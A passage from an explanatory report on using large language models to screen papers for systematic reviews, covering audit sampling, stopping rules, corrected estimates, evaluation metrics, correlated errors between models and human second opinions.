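| 2,000 | 10 | 89% | 49 hours |
| 3,700 | 4 | 95% | 91 hours |

To establish a recall of 95%, the team has to rule out five or more missed papers. To do that, they need to check a sample of about 45% of the discarded papers and find no relevant ones in it.

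These figures hold only if the sample is random and its readers make no mistakes. In the trial that Adam and colleagues cite, a single screener overlooked about 13% of relevant papers on average. If the readers do the same, finding no relevant papers in a sample of 3,700 is consistent with up to six misses by the model instead of four.

The team must also fix the number of samples in advance. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which a team finds a relevant paper in its sample, adds it to the training data, resumes the review and later draws another sample. The team repeats this until a sample is clean, meaning it contains no relevant papers. Suppose a filter is bad enough that each sample has only a 5% chance of being clean. Over ten independent samples, the chance of getting at least one clean sample is 40%.

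Audits are more informative when a review includes many papers and excludes few. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded records, including at least two from each of 41 exclusion categories, and found seven eligible. The review estimates that about 21 more eligible records remained among the other 469. Because it had included 1,522 papers, its estimated recall was still 98.6% (95% confidence interval 97.5% to 99.8%) for the records its searches had returned.

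An audit figure can also mislead if it mixes papers that people checked at different rates. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 discarded 2,067 of 2,245 records. People then checked every record it had kept, but only a sample of those it had discarded. The review reports 99.1% recall on this verification set, with one of roughly 110 relevant records missed. But the missed record came from the sample, so it stands for others that nobody read. If the sample had covered a tenth of the discarded records, the one miss would represent about ten, and recall over the whole collection would be about 92%.

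### Papers just below the cut-off

If the filter gives graded scores, like the rating scale in *SESR-Eval*, reviewers can start with the discarded papers that nearly passed. This works better than reading discarded papers at random only if the relevant ones cluster near the cut-off.

Discarded papers that scored just below the cutoff aren't always the most likely to be relevant. *LLM4SCREENLIT* reanalyses an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated papers for two software engineering reviews, and a rating of 5 or more meant inclusion. In the first review, 15 of the 56 papers rated 4 were relevant (27%), compared with 20 of the 252 rated lower (8%). In the second, only 2 of the 20 papers rated 4 were relevant (10%), compared with 14 of the 49 rated lower (29%). Checking the papers rated 4 first would have worked well in the first review, but worse than checking discarded papers in random order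 in the second.

A team can guard against this by sampling every part of the discarded pile at a known rate. Suppose GPT-5 had scored its papers, and the team read 500 of the 1,000 discarded papers nearest the cut-off and 300 of the other 7,185. To estimate the total number of misses, the team would count each relevant paper from the first group twice and each one from the second about 24 times, because each paper read represents that many in its group.

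This design finds more papers but hardly improves the guarantee. Even if neither sample contained a relevant paper, about 70 could remain in the far group alone.

### Known papers and citations

Reviewers can also test a filter by seeding, which means putting papers they know to be relevant into the collection and counting how many the filter keeps. If the filter keeps all of 14 randomly chosen relevant papers, the team can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 80%, since a filter with lower recall would keep all 14 less than 5% of the time (0.8¹⁴ is 0.044). For the same confidence that recall is at least 95%, the filter would have to keep all of 59 such papers.

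The seeds must be a random sample of all the relevant papers, but the papers a team already knows usually aren't, because they come mostly from subfields it knows well. If relevant papers were as rare as in the Konstanz collection, the team would have to label about 1,300 randomly chosen papers to get 14 seeds.

Reviewers can also find wrongly discarded papers without drawing a sample, by looking through the reference lists of the papers they kept and sometimes through later papers that cite them. This is called snowballing. Joos and colleagues expect it to recover most papers that LLMSurver wrongly discards, though they did not measure this. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which the reviewers stopped screening after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, leaving 32,538 unread. Reference lists then led them to relevant papers among those.

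Snowballing can recover missing papers that have citation links to the kept ones. It is weakest for very recent papers, which few others cite yet, and for research communities that don't cite each other. If a filter discards a whole subfield, the kept papers may contain few links to it. Reviewers also can't reliably estimate how many papers are still missing from the number recovered this way, because well-cited papers are easier to find. But if the filter had seen a recovered paper, they know it was wrongly excluded and can use it to revise the instructions.

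### Deciding when to stop reading

Reviewers can rank the discarded papers by the filter's score and read from the top, instead of sampling them. They then need a rule for when to stop. Most research on such rules concerns active learning, where the ranking changes as people label papers.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, turned the audit calculation into a stopping rule. At some point the reviewers leave the ranking and read the remaining papers in random order. They then calculate the smallest number of relevant papers that, if present when random reading began, would put recall below the target:

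K = ⌊F / t − B + 1⌋.

F is the number of relevant papers found so far, B is the number found before random reading began, t is the target recall, and the brackets mean rounding down. The reviewers stop when the chance of finding as few relevant papers as they did, if K relevant papers had been there, falls below 5%. With GPT-5's 80 relevant papers, a 95% target and a random sample that contains no relevant papers, K is 80/0.95 − 80 + 1, which rounds down to 5. The rule then requires reading 3,700 papers, the same number as the audit.

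The amount of extra reading depends heavily on how many relevant papers the collection contains. In one test collection, reviewers who had found 45 of the 47 relevant papers would still have 5,029 papers unread, and K would be 3. They would need to read about 3,200 more papers without finding a relevant one. In another collection, with 240 relevant papers, K was 13 when recall reached 95%, so reading about 700 of the remaining 3,369 papers would be enough.

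Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated the rule on 21 collections, 100 times each. It stopped before reaching 95% recall in 3.29% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the latest papers in the ranking as if they were a random sample stopped too early in 0.95% of runs and saved 17%. The variant is safe only if the papers at the top of the ranking are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. This may not hold if the ranker puts papers from an undervalued subfield at the bottom. Random reading works however poor the ranker is.

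Simpler rules save more work but are unreliable. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saved 41% of the reading, but it missed the recall target in 39% of runs. Kempny and colleagues ran 35,000 simulations on five reviews and found no safe fixed number. To find every relevant paper, reviewers had to read 2.9% of the collection on average in one review and 76.9% in another. Estimating the number of relevant papers from an initial sample and stopping once that many were found worked reliably in only 2% of simulations.

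Reviewers using the 2020 rule repeat the test after each paper, so a lucky run could make them stop too early, as the rule's authors acknowledge. Lewis and colleagues avoid this by fixing the stopping point in advance. For example, one group labels a random sample containing 30 relevant papers, and the main reviewers, who don't know which papers are in it, stop when they have found 28 of the 30. This gives 95% confidence of at least 80% recall. With only 14 relevant papers in the sample, they would have to find all of them for the same guarantee, and the last may be far down the ranking. In a simulation on news articles, the worst-case amount of reviewing for one topic was 14 times higher with 14 relevant articles in the sample than with 30.

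Other researchers estimate the total number of relevant papers as reading proceeds. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) borrows a method for estimating animal populations, which infers the number of animals never caught from the numbers caught once and caught twice. The cautious version stops when recall would meet the target even if the true total were at the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval, and the optimistic version uses the estimate itself. Papers that are hard to find by every route contribute little to those counts, so the method can underestimate how many relevant papers remain.

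Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, drop the recall target and stop when the papers already read contain enough information for a decision. On reviews of diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusion matched the one from all the evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also weighs the effort of further reading against the value of a better decision. Rules like these suit a team that needs an answer more than a complete list. But a stable conclusion is reassuring only if the unread papers resemble the read ones. A filter that discards trials with small effects would produce a stable but wrong average.

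There is no agreed standard yet for when to stop screening. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, argue that a stopping rule should let users set the recall target, report a reliable level of confidence, and need no settings that depend on knowing the outcome. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant papers does not meet the last requirement. They also note that the Cochrane handbook, the main guide for medical reviews, did not recommend stopping early, but reviewers do it anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 published reviews and similar syntheses that had excluded records automatically. Of these, 57 gave no stopping rule and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations.

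Software is no longer much of an obstacle, because the free Python library Buscarpy carries out the 2020 calculation. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the library.

### Correcting totals and averages

Sometimes researchers want a number more than the papers themselves, such as how many papers study a subject or what share of them report a user study. Prediction-powered inference and related methods can supply it by correcting the model's total with human labels:

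corrected total = Σ fᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ.

The first sum covers every paper, and fᵢ is the model's label, 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. The second sum covers only the papers that people checked, where yᵢ is the human label and πᵢ is the chance that the team would select that paper for checking.

In the basic form of prediction-powered inference, every paper has the same chance of being selected. Design-based supervised learning, a related method from the social sciences, lets the chances differ as long as the researchers know them, so they can sample more heavily near the cut-off.

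Suppose that, in the design described above, four of GPT-5's eight misses were among the 1,000 papers nearest the cut-off. The model's own total is the 138 papers it kept. People read all of these, so π is 1, and they subtract the 58 false inclusions. They also read half of the near group and find two relevant papers, which add 2/0.5, or 4. They find none among the 300 papers from the far group. The corrected total is 138 − 58 + 4 = 84, close to the true 88.

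The method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Here the far sample missed all four remaining papers, which would happen about 84% of the time. If it had included one, that paper would have added 24 to the estimate, raising it to 108.

To correct an average, researchers apply the formula to both the numerator and the denominator. If the corrected counts are 84 relevant papers and 42 relevant papers with a user study, the corrected share is 42/84, or 50%. The human labels must be accurate, and every paper must have some chance of being selected, because no formula can correct for the papers in the far group if the team never samples it.

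Recall estimates also have a small bias, because recall is divided by the total number of relevant papers, which is uncertain. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives a case where true recall was 0.25 but the estimates averaged 0.31. The bias is greatest when samples are small and relevant papers are rare. With samples of 300 from GPT-5's discarded papers, the estimates would average about 93%, while the true recall is 91%. Most samples would contain no relevant papers and give an estimate of 100%.

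The corrected total of 84 includes the 80 papers the filter kept and the two the audit found, which implies that about two more are missing but doesn't identify them. This estimate may be enough for a survey of how a field is growing, but a meta-analysis needs the results of the missing trials.

### What to report

Published tests often leave out the numbers readers need to judge these risks. Of the 29 papers that *LLM4SCREENLIT* examined, only seven gave the full confusion matrix (the four counts of relevant and irrelevant papers kept and discarded). Five claimed to save work, but none of them quantified the harm of missing relevant papers.

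*LLM4SCREENLIT* recommends publishing all four counts, from which readers can calculate any other measure. It also asks for "lost evidence", the share of relevant papers missed, which is 1 minus recall. To compare filters, it recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the agreement between the filter's decisions and the reference labels. The MCC is 1 for a perfect filter and about 0 for one that guesses:

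MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of relevant papers kept and discarded, and FP and TN are the numbers of irrelevant papers kept and discarded. The ordinary MCC does not account for missing a relevant paper being worse than keeping an irrelevant one. The weighted version (WMCC) therefore multiplies TP and FN by a weight w, with 10 as the suggested default. The table gives both measures for four models on the Konstanz papers, calculated from the counts that Joos and colleagues published.

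| Model | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept | MCC | WMCC, w = 10 | WMCC, w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 39 | 0.759 | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16 | 30 | 0.757 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 58 | 0.723 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3 | 134 | 0.607 | 0.904 | 0.944 |

Each measure ranks a different model first. The weight of 10 has no independent justification, as *LLM4SCREENLIT* acknowledges, and one of the 29 papers used a weight of 30. A team should therefore choose its weight before seeing the results, or report results for several weights.

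The choice of measure can matter much more than it does here. In a software engineering review of 9,695 papers, the most accurate of nine models discarded 63.3% of the relevant papers. The model with the best MCC discarded 43.9%, and the one with the best WMCC discarded 5.8%.

All these measures depend on the number of relevant papers missed, which a team running a new review doesn't know. *LLM4SCREENLIT* therefore recommends setting a limit on lost evidence in advance and testing the filter on a random sample. If the loss exceeds the limit, it recommends changing the filter or returning the screening to people. One limit it suggests is that the lower confidence limit for recall must be above 80%. By the calculation for seeds, that takes at least 14 relevant papers in the sample, even if the filter misses none.

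Its advice on calculating that limit is less convincing. It rejects the usual binomial formula because abstracts in a collection are not independent, and proposes drawing repeated subsamples from the labelled sample instead. But picking papers at random justifies the formula (or its exact version for a finite collection), however similar the abstracts are. Subsampling also fails in the most important case. If the filter missed nothing in the sample, every subsample would give an estimated recall of 100%, and the interval would have no width.

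## Second opinions from other models and from people

A second opinion on every paper can catch some relevant ones before anyone discards them, but only if the second judge doesn't make all the same mistakes as the first. If two judges each miss 10% of the relevant papers, together they could miss anywhere from none to 10%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

### Discarding a paper only if every model does

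LLMSurver can run several models on the same papers and discard a paper only if all of them answer DISCARD. If any model answers INCLUDE, the paper goes to a person. Under this rule, the combined recall can't be lower than that of the model with the highest recall. But every irrelevant paper that any model keeps also goes to a person, so adding a model can increase the amount of reading but never reduce it.

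Joos and colleagues tried the rule on the Konstanz papers with five groups of models from autumn 2025.

| Group | Models | Relevant papers missed (of 88) | Irrelevant papers kept (of 8,235) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 3 | 6 | 426 |
| Larger open models | 5 | 0 | 382 |
| Commercial models | 5 | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 0 | 166 |
| All models | 13 | 0 | 653 |

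The mixed trio did best. Llama 3.3 70B alone missed three relevant papers and kept 140 irrelevant ones. Adding the other two models recovered all three but also let in 26 more irrelevant papers. A person could screen the 254 papers the trio kept in about six hours, compared with about 206 hours for the whole collection. Running all thirteen models would have added 487 irrelevant papers and no relevant ones.

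The mid-2024 models did nearly as well. All five together kept 87 of the 88 relevant papers and 862 irrelevant ones. The three commercial models among them also kept 87 relevant papers, but only 167 irrelevant ones. The one relevant paper that every model discarded was ambiguous even to the human reviewers.

Perfect recall on 88 papers is weaker evidence than it looks. A trio with a true recall of 97% would keep all 88 about 7% of the time, and one with a true recall of 96% would do so about 3% of the time. The researchers also picked this trio as the best combination after seeing the results, and thirteen models can form 286 trios. Many of these share members, so they aren't 286 independent chances at a perfect score, but luck probably contributed to the best result. A fair test would choose the trio before running it on another review.

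### Models that miss the same papers

If models made their mistakes independently, a few mediocre ones would make an excellent group. The three small models in the table missed 16, 8 and 32 of the 88 relevant papers. With independent errors, the expected number of papers missed by all three is

88 × (16/88) × (8/88) × (32/88) ≈ 0.5.

All three models missed the same six papers. The model with the fewest misses missed eight, so the other two had also discarded three-quarters of the papers it missed.

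DeepSeek built its small model on Qwen3 8B, which was also one of the three models, so their two votes were probably less independent than they appeared. But this calculation can't show that the relationship caused the overlap, because some papers are hard for any model. If all the misses fell among 32 hard papers and the models erred independently within that set, the three would still miss four papers in common on average (32 × 16/32 × 8/32 × 32/32). An unrelated model might recover a paper lost through shared training, but not one whose abstract leaves out the deciding fact.

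The overlap between two judges follows from their error rates and the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula, which for two filters becomes

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of relevant papers that each filter misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 10% and their errors are independent, 1% of relevant papers are missed by both. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 4.2%.

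Review teams often hope to lower the correlation by combining models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They mostly used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

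This follows from the formula. If two filters each miss 10% of relevant papers, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one filter with a model that misses 5% reduces that share to 2.9%. A team choosing a second model should therefore give high recall priority over being unrelated to the first model.

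The direction of a model's errors also matters. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had models judge Wikipedia articles against search queries and found that some labelled too many articles relevant, while larger, newer ones were too strict. Two strict models may well discard the same borderline papers. Under LLMSurver's rule, a more inclusive second model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, protects recall better but leaves more papers to read.

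Developers' names don't reliably show which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a connection. It also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. The questions were multiple-choice, so two models could both be wrong and still choose different answers. This can't happen when two filters both wrongly discard a paper, so for screening it is more useful to measure how often they are wrong about the same papers.

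### What nine votes are worth

Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then converted the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

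effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The panel of nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which gave it 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models of this kind can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Human annotators had 5.79 effective votes on the same measure.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. To check whether hard items could explain the overlap, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators had disagreed. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer groups. Difficulty may explain somewhat more, because this measure misses items that are hard for models but easy for people.

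The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or combining them with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap.

These results count against majority voting more than against LLMSurver's rule, because only a majority vote can discard a paper that the best model would have kept. Both rules discard any relevant paper that every model wrongly rejects. Having the models discuss their answers may not help either. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* cites a 2026 experiment by Akinseloyin and others in which debate between models gave no consistent advantage over averaging their relevance scores.

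### Accepting only unanimous decisions

*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes that three models judge every abstract. If they all agree to include or exclude a paper, the software accepts their decision, and people decide the rest.

Across six datasets, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of abstracts. The table shows how well those unanimous decisions matched the human ones.

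| Dataset | Abstracts with full agreement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown 2016 | 157 of 200 | 97% | 96% |
| Meijboom 2021 | 75 of 132 | 100% | 64% |
| Menon 2022 | 106 of 173 | 85% | 100% |
| Measles | 1,633 of 1,998 | 88% | 93% |
| New review, several human screeners | 402 of 471 | 98% | 92% |
| New review, at least one human screener | 2,049 of 2,499 | 99% | 84% |

The study reports a significant improvement on every measure when full agreement is required instead of a majority vote. But the figures for full agreement leave out the papers on which the models disagreed, which were probably the hardest, while majority voting had to decide every paper. Leaving those papers out would produce part of the improvement without any change in the models' judgments.

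The review's overall recall also depends on how well people judge the disputed papers. If they found every relevant one, overall recall would be higher than the table shows, but the review would still miss the relevant papers that all three models had rejected. The published percentages imply roughly 65 of these in the measles dataset.

With the same models, the full-agreement procedure and LLMSurver's lose the same papers at the model stage, because both discard only papers that every model rejects. LLMSurver's users check all the remaining papers, whereas the full-agreement procedure skips this check for papers that every model accepts. That saves some reading but can't improve recall.

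As a safeguard, the procedure has several people first screen 10% to 20% of the records and settle their disagreements. The team goes back to manual screening if the models do badly on that sample. This safeguard works best when relevant papers are common. If 1% of 2,500 papers were relevant, a 20% sample would contain about five relevant ones, too few to distinguish a recall of 85% from one of 99%.

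Hida and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Thode and others in which combining models by unanimity reached 99% recall and 27% precision on software engineering papers. But unanimity among models is weaker evidence than unanimity among independent judges. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges as accurate as those models would almost never have all given the same wrong answer. Fröbe and colleagues also reported in 2025 that models judging search results agree with one another more than they agree with people.

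Some errors that models share can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. In different tests, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It can't detect an error when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. A review team could similarly ask whether a paper meets a criterion and, in a separate prompt, whether it fails to meet it.

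### How many relevant papers people miss

Joos and colleagues argue that their models make no more errors than people, whose error rate they put at 0.5% to 9%. Those figures come from general methods for estimating human reliability, one of them designed for control-room operators, and not from measurements of people screening papers. An error rate over all decisions would also be misleading, because discarding every paper in the Konstanz collection would give an error rate of only 1.06%, near the bottom of that range.

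People do much worse when measured on relevant papers alone. In the 2020 trial mentioned earlier, a single screener missed 13.4% of them on average and a pair missed 2.5%. If the two screeners' errors were independent, a pair would have missed 1.8% (0.134 × 0.134). The small gap implies a correlation of about 0.06, far below the 0.26 to 0.39 that Gorbett and colleagues and Kohli found between models. The tasks were different, and averaging over screeners of unequal skill makes the estimate rough, but it suggests that a second person helps so much because two people tend to overlook different papers.

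People also disagree about what is relevant, however careful they are. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) collects earlier measurements from research on search engines. Two groups of trained assessors who labelled the same documents had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, and the figure was 0.41 on a collection of medical papers. In another study, assessors who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time. Some of a filter's apparent errors are therefore papers that reviewers would also have disagreed about.

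### People and models on the same records

The most direct comparison comes from the review of research on the social meaning of gaze. The lead reviewer screened all 1,131 records alone, and four trained students divided the same records among themselves. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then screened them in several ways. Of the 316 records that were eligible, the lead reviewer kept 262, GPT-5.4 kept 261 and the students kept 260. All three sent between 42% and 45% of the records for full-text reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 265 of the eligible records but sent 57% of all records for full-text reading.

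GPT-5.4 achieved this result when it received about 100 records per conversation. When it received all 1,131 in one file, it found only 211 of the eligible records. With the same change, the number Gemini 3 found fell from 244 to 209. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the set-up, so it can't establish why the numbers fell, but a recall figure for GPT-5.4 clearly doesn't apply to every way of using it.

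Although the lead reviewer, the students and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal recall, some pairs worked much better than others. The table shows how many eligible records both members of each pair missed, and how many they would be expected to miss if their errors were independent. The expected numbers are calculated here from the published counts.

| Pair | Eligible records both missed (of 316) | Expected by chance | Records kept by either (of 1,131) |
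|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and students | 6 | 9.6 | 647 |
| Lead reviewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8.7 | 762 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9.4 | 648 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 20 | 9.7 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 21 | 12.5 | 820 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 40 | 9.4 | 548 |

Running GPT-5.4 again was the weakest kind of second opinion. It recovered 15 of the 55 eligible records that the first run had missed, while the lead reviewer recovered 46 of them. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 together found 307 eligible records, and the lead reviewer and the students together found 310, with almost the same amount of full-text reading.

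The study's design favors pairs that include the lead reviewer, who also decided, after reading the full texts, which records were eligible. The standard therefore probably matches this reviewer's understanding of the criteria better than anyone else's. The students paired with GPT-5.4 missed 20 records, which may be a better guide to how an ordinary screener and a model would perform together.

The other problem is that nobody checked 209 of the rejected records. Any eligible ones among them are joint misses that the table leaves out. If there were 20, the lead reviewer and the students would have jointly missed 26 eligible records, compared with about 17 expected if their errors were independent. So the table doesn't establish that people's errors are independent. But the omission doesn't easily explain the wide gap between the first row and the last, since a second run of GPT-5.4 would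 probably have missed most of the omitted records too.

Screening took the people far longer than it took GPT-5.4. The lead reviewer spent 19.6 hours and the students spent 27.1 hours in total. GPT-5.4's first run took about 75 minutes, including the time to produce the spreadsheets, and needed roughly 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention.

Hida and colleagues cite a related result from Costalonga and others, who tested older classifiers in 2025 on an update to a software engineering review. Pairs of people came closer to the final selection than a person paired with a classifier.

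### Seeing the model's verdict first

A second opinion from a person is useful only if the first opinion doesn't determine it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, even against the evidence. Anchoring is a related effect in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. Either could make a reviewer overlook a paper they would have kept if judging it unaided.

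Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These percentages can't be applied to screening abstracts, but the study shows that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it.

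Reviewers have good reason to trust a model that screens papers, but that trust may make them worse at catching its mistakes. GPT-5 discarded 8,185 Konstanz papers, of which eight were relevant. A reviewer checking those decisions would find about one mistake in every 1,000 papers, or one for every 25 hours of reading. After hours without finding a mistake, the reviewer could easily read the next abstract less carefully.

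For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are relevant and a model misses ten of them. A reviewer misses 13% of relevant papers, independently of the model, and the team keeps any paper that either would include.

A reviewer who doesn't see the model's verdicts recovers 8.7 of the ten papers on average and misses 1.3. If seeing the verdicts first halves the reviewer's corrections, they miss 5.7. The reading takes about 247 hours either way, unless the reviewer reads less carefully.

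The team could instead use two models and have a person read only the papers on which they disagree. Suppose each model misses ten relevant papers and wrongly keeps 100 irrelevant ones, half of which the other model also keeps. If the correlation between their misses is 0.36, both models reject 4.2 relevant papers and disagree about another 11.5, of which the reviewer overlooks 1.5.

| Way of checking | Relevant papers lost (of 100) | Human reading | Errors that remain |
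|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, every paper | 1.3 | 247 hours | Papers that the model and the reviewer both miss |
| Verdict shown, every paper | 5.7 | Up to 247 hours | The same, plus wrong verdicts that the reviewer accepts |
| Disagreements between two models only | 5.7 | 3 hours | Papers that both models reject, plus the reviewer's slips on disputed papers |

Under these assumptions, a reviewer who reads only the disagreements loses as many papers as one who checks every paper with the verdicts shown, but does about a hundredth of the work. This comparison depends heavily on the share of corrections that reviewers give up when they see the verdict. If that share were only a tenth, checking every paper with the verdicts shown would lose just 2.2 papers. Each team would have to measure the share for its own reviewers, which it could do by showing the verdicts for a random half of a sample and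 hiding them for the rest.

The totals also don't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern. A blind reviewer's mistakes are fairly scattered, but the papers that two models both reject may have something in common, such as an unusual term or an application that both treat as too specialised. A team that reads only the disagreements will never see those papers, so it also needs to audit papers on which the models agree.

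A reviewer can record a decision before seeing the model's verdict, and the software can then show the verdict and ask for another look only if the two differ. This keeps most of the benefit of both opinions with little extra effort, because the reviewer's first judgement stays independent and the model's verdict can still reveal a mistake. The first decisions also provide labels for measuring the filter. Labels made after seeing the verdict would tend to agree with it and make the filter look better than it is.

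When people can read only a small share of the papers, it matters more which ones they read. In *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025) use a model's predictions to choose which documents people label, then use those labels to correct the predictions for the rest. They report better results than existing methods with almost any labelling budget. Saha and colleagues describe the aim as calibrating the model's confidence with a small set of human labels, then having people label the documents where that confidence is low. Takehi and colleagues tested the method on collections for evaluating search engines. In screening, it would still leave out relevant papers that the calibrated model confidently rejects.

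### What official guidance asks for

The main guides to systematic reviewing already call for a second opinion. According to the full-agreement study, Cochrane, the Joanna Briggs Institute (now JBI), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the Institute of Medicine all advise that at least two people screen titles and abstracts. The study notes that this is a heavy burden for small or poorly funded groups, which are also the most likely to consider using a model as the second screener.

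In a 2025 position statement, Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence supported RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for people who develop, evaluate or use AI tools for evidence synthesis. Under the statement, reviewers remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. They may use it if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and people must oversee it. Reviewers must also report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, which would include a filter's INCLUDE or DISCARD.

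The requirement to show that a tool won't compromise rigour is the hardest to meet. Suppose a team wants to replace its second screener with a model, and must show with 95% confidence that the new pair finds at least 95% of relevant papers. By the earlier calculation for known papers, the pair would have to find all 59 papers in a random sample of relevant ones. Many reviews have fewer than 59 relevant papers, so the team would often need evidence from earlier reviews of similar subjects.
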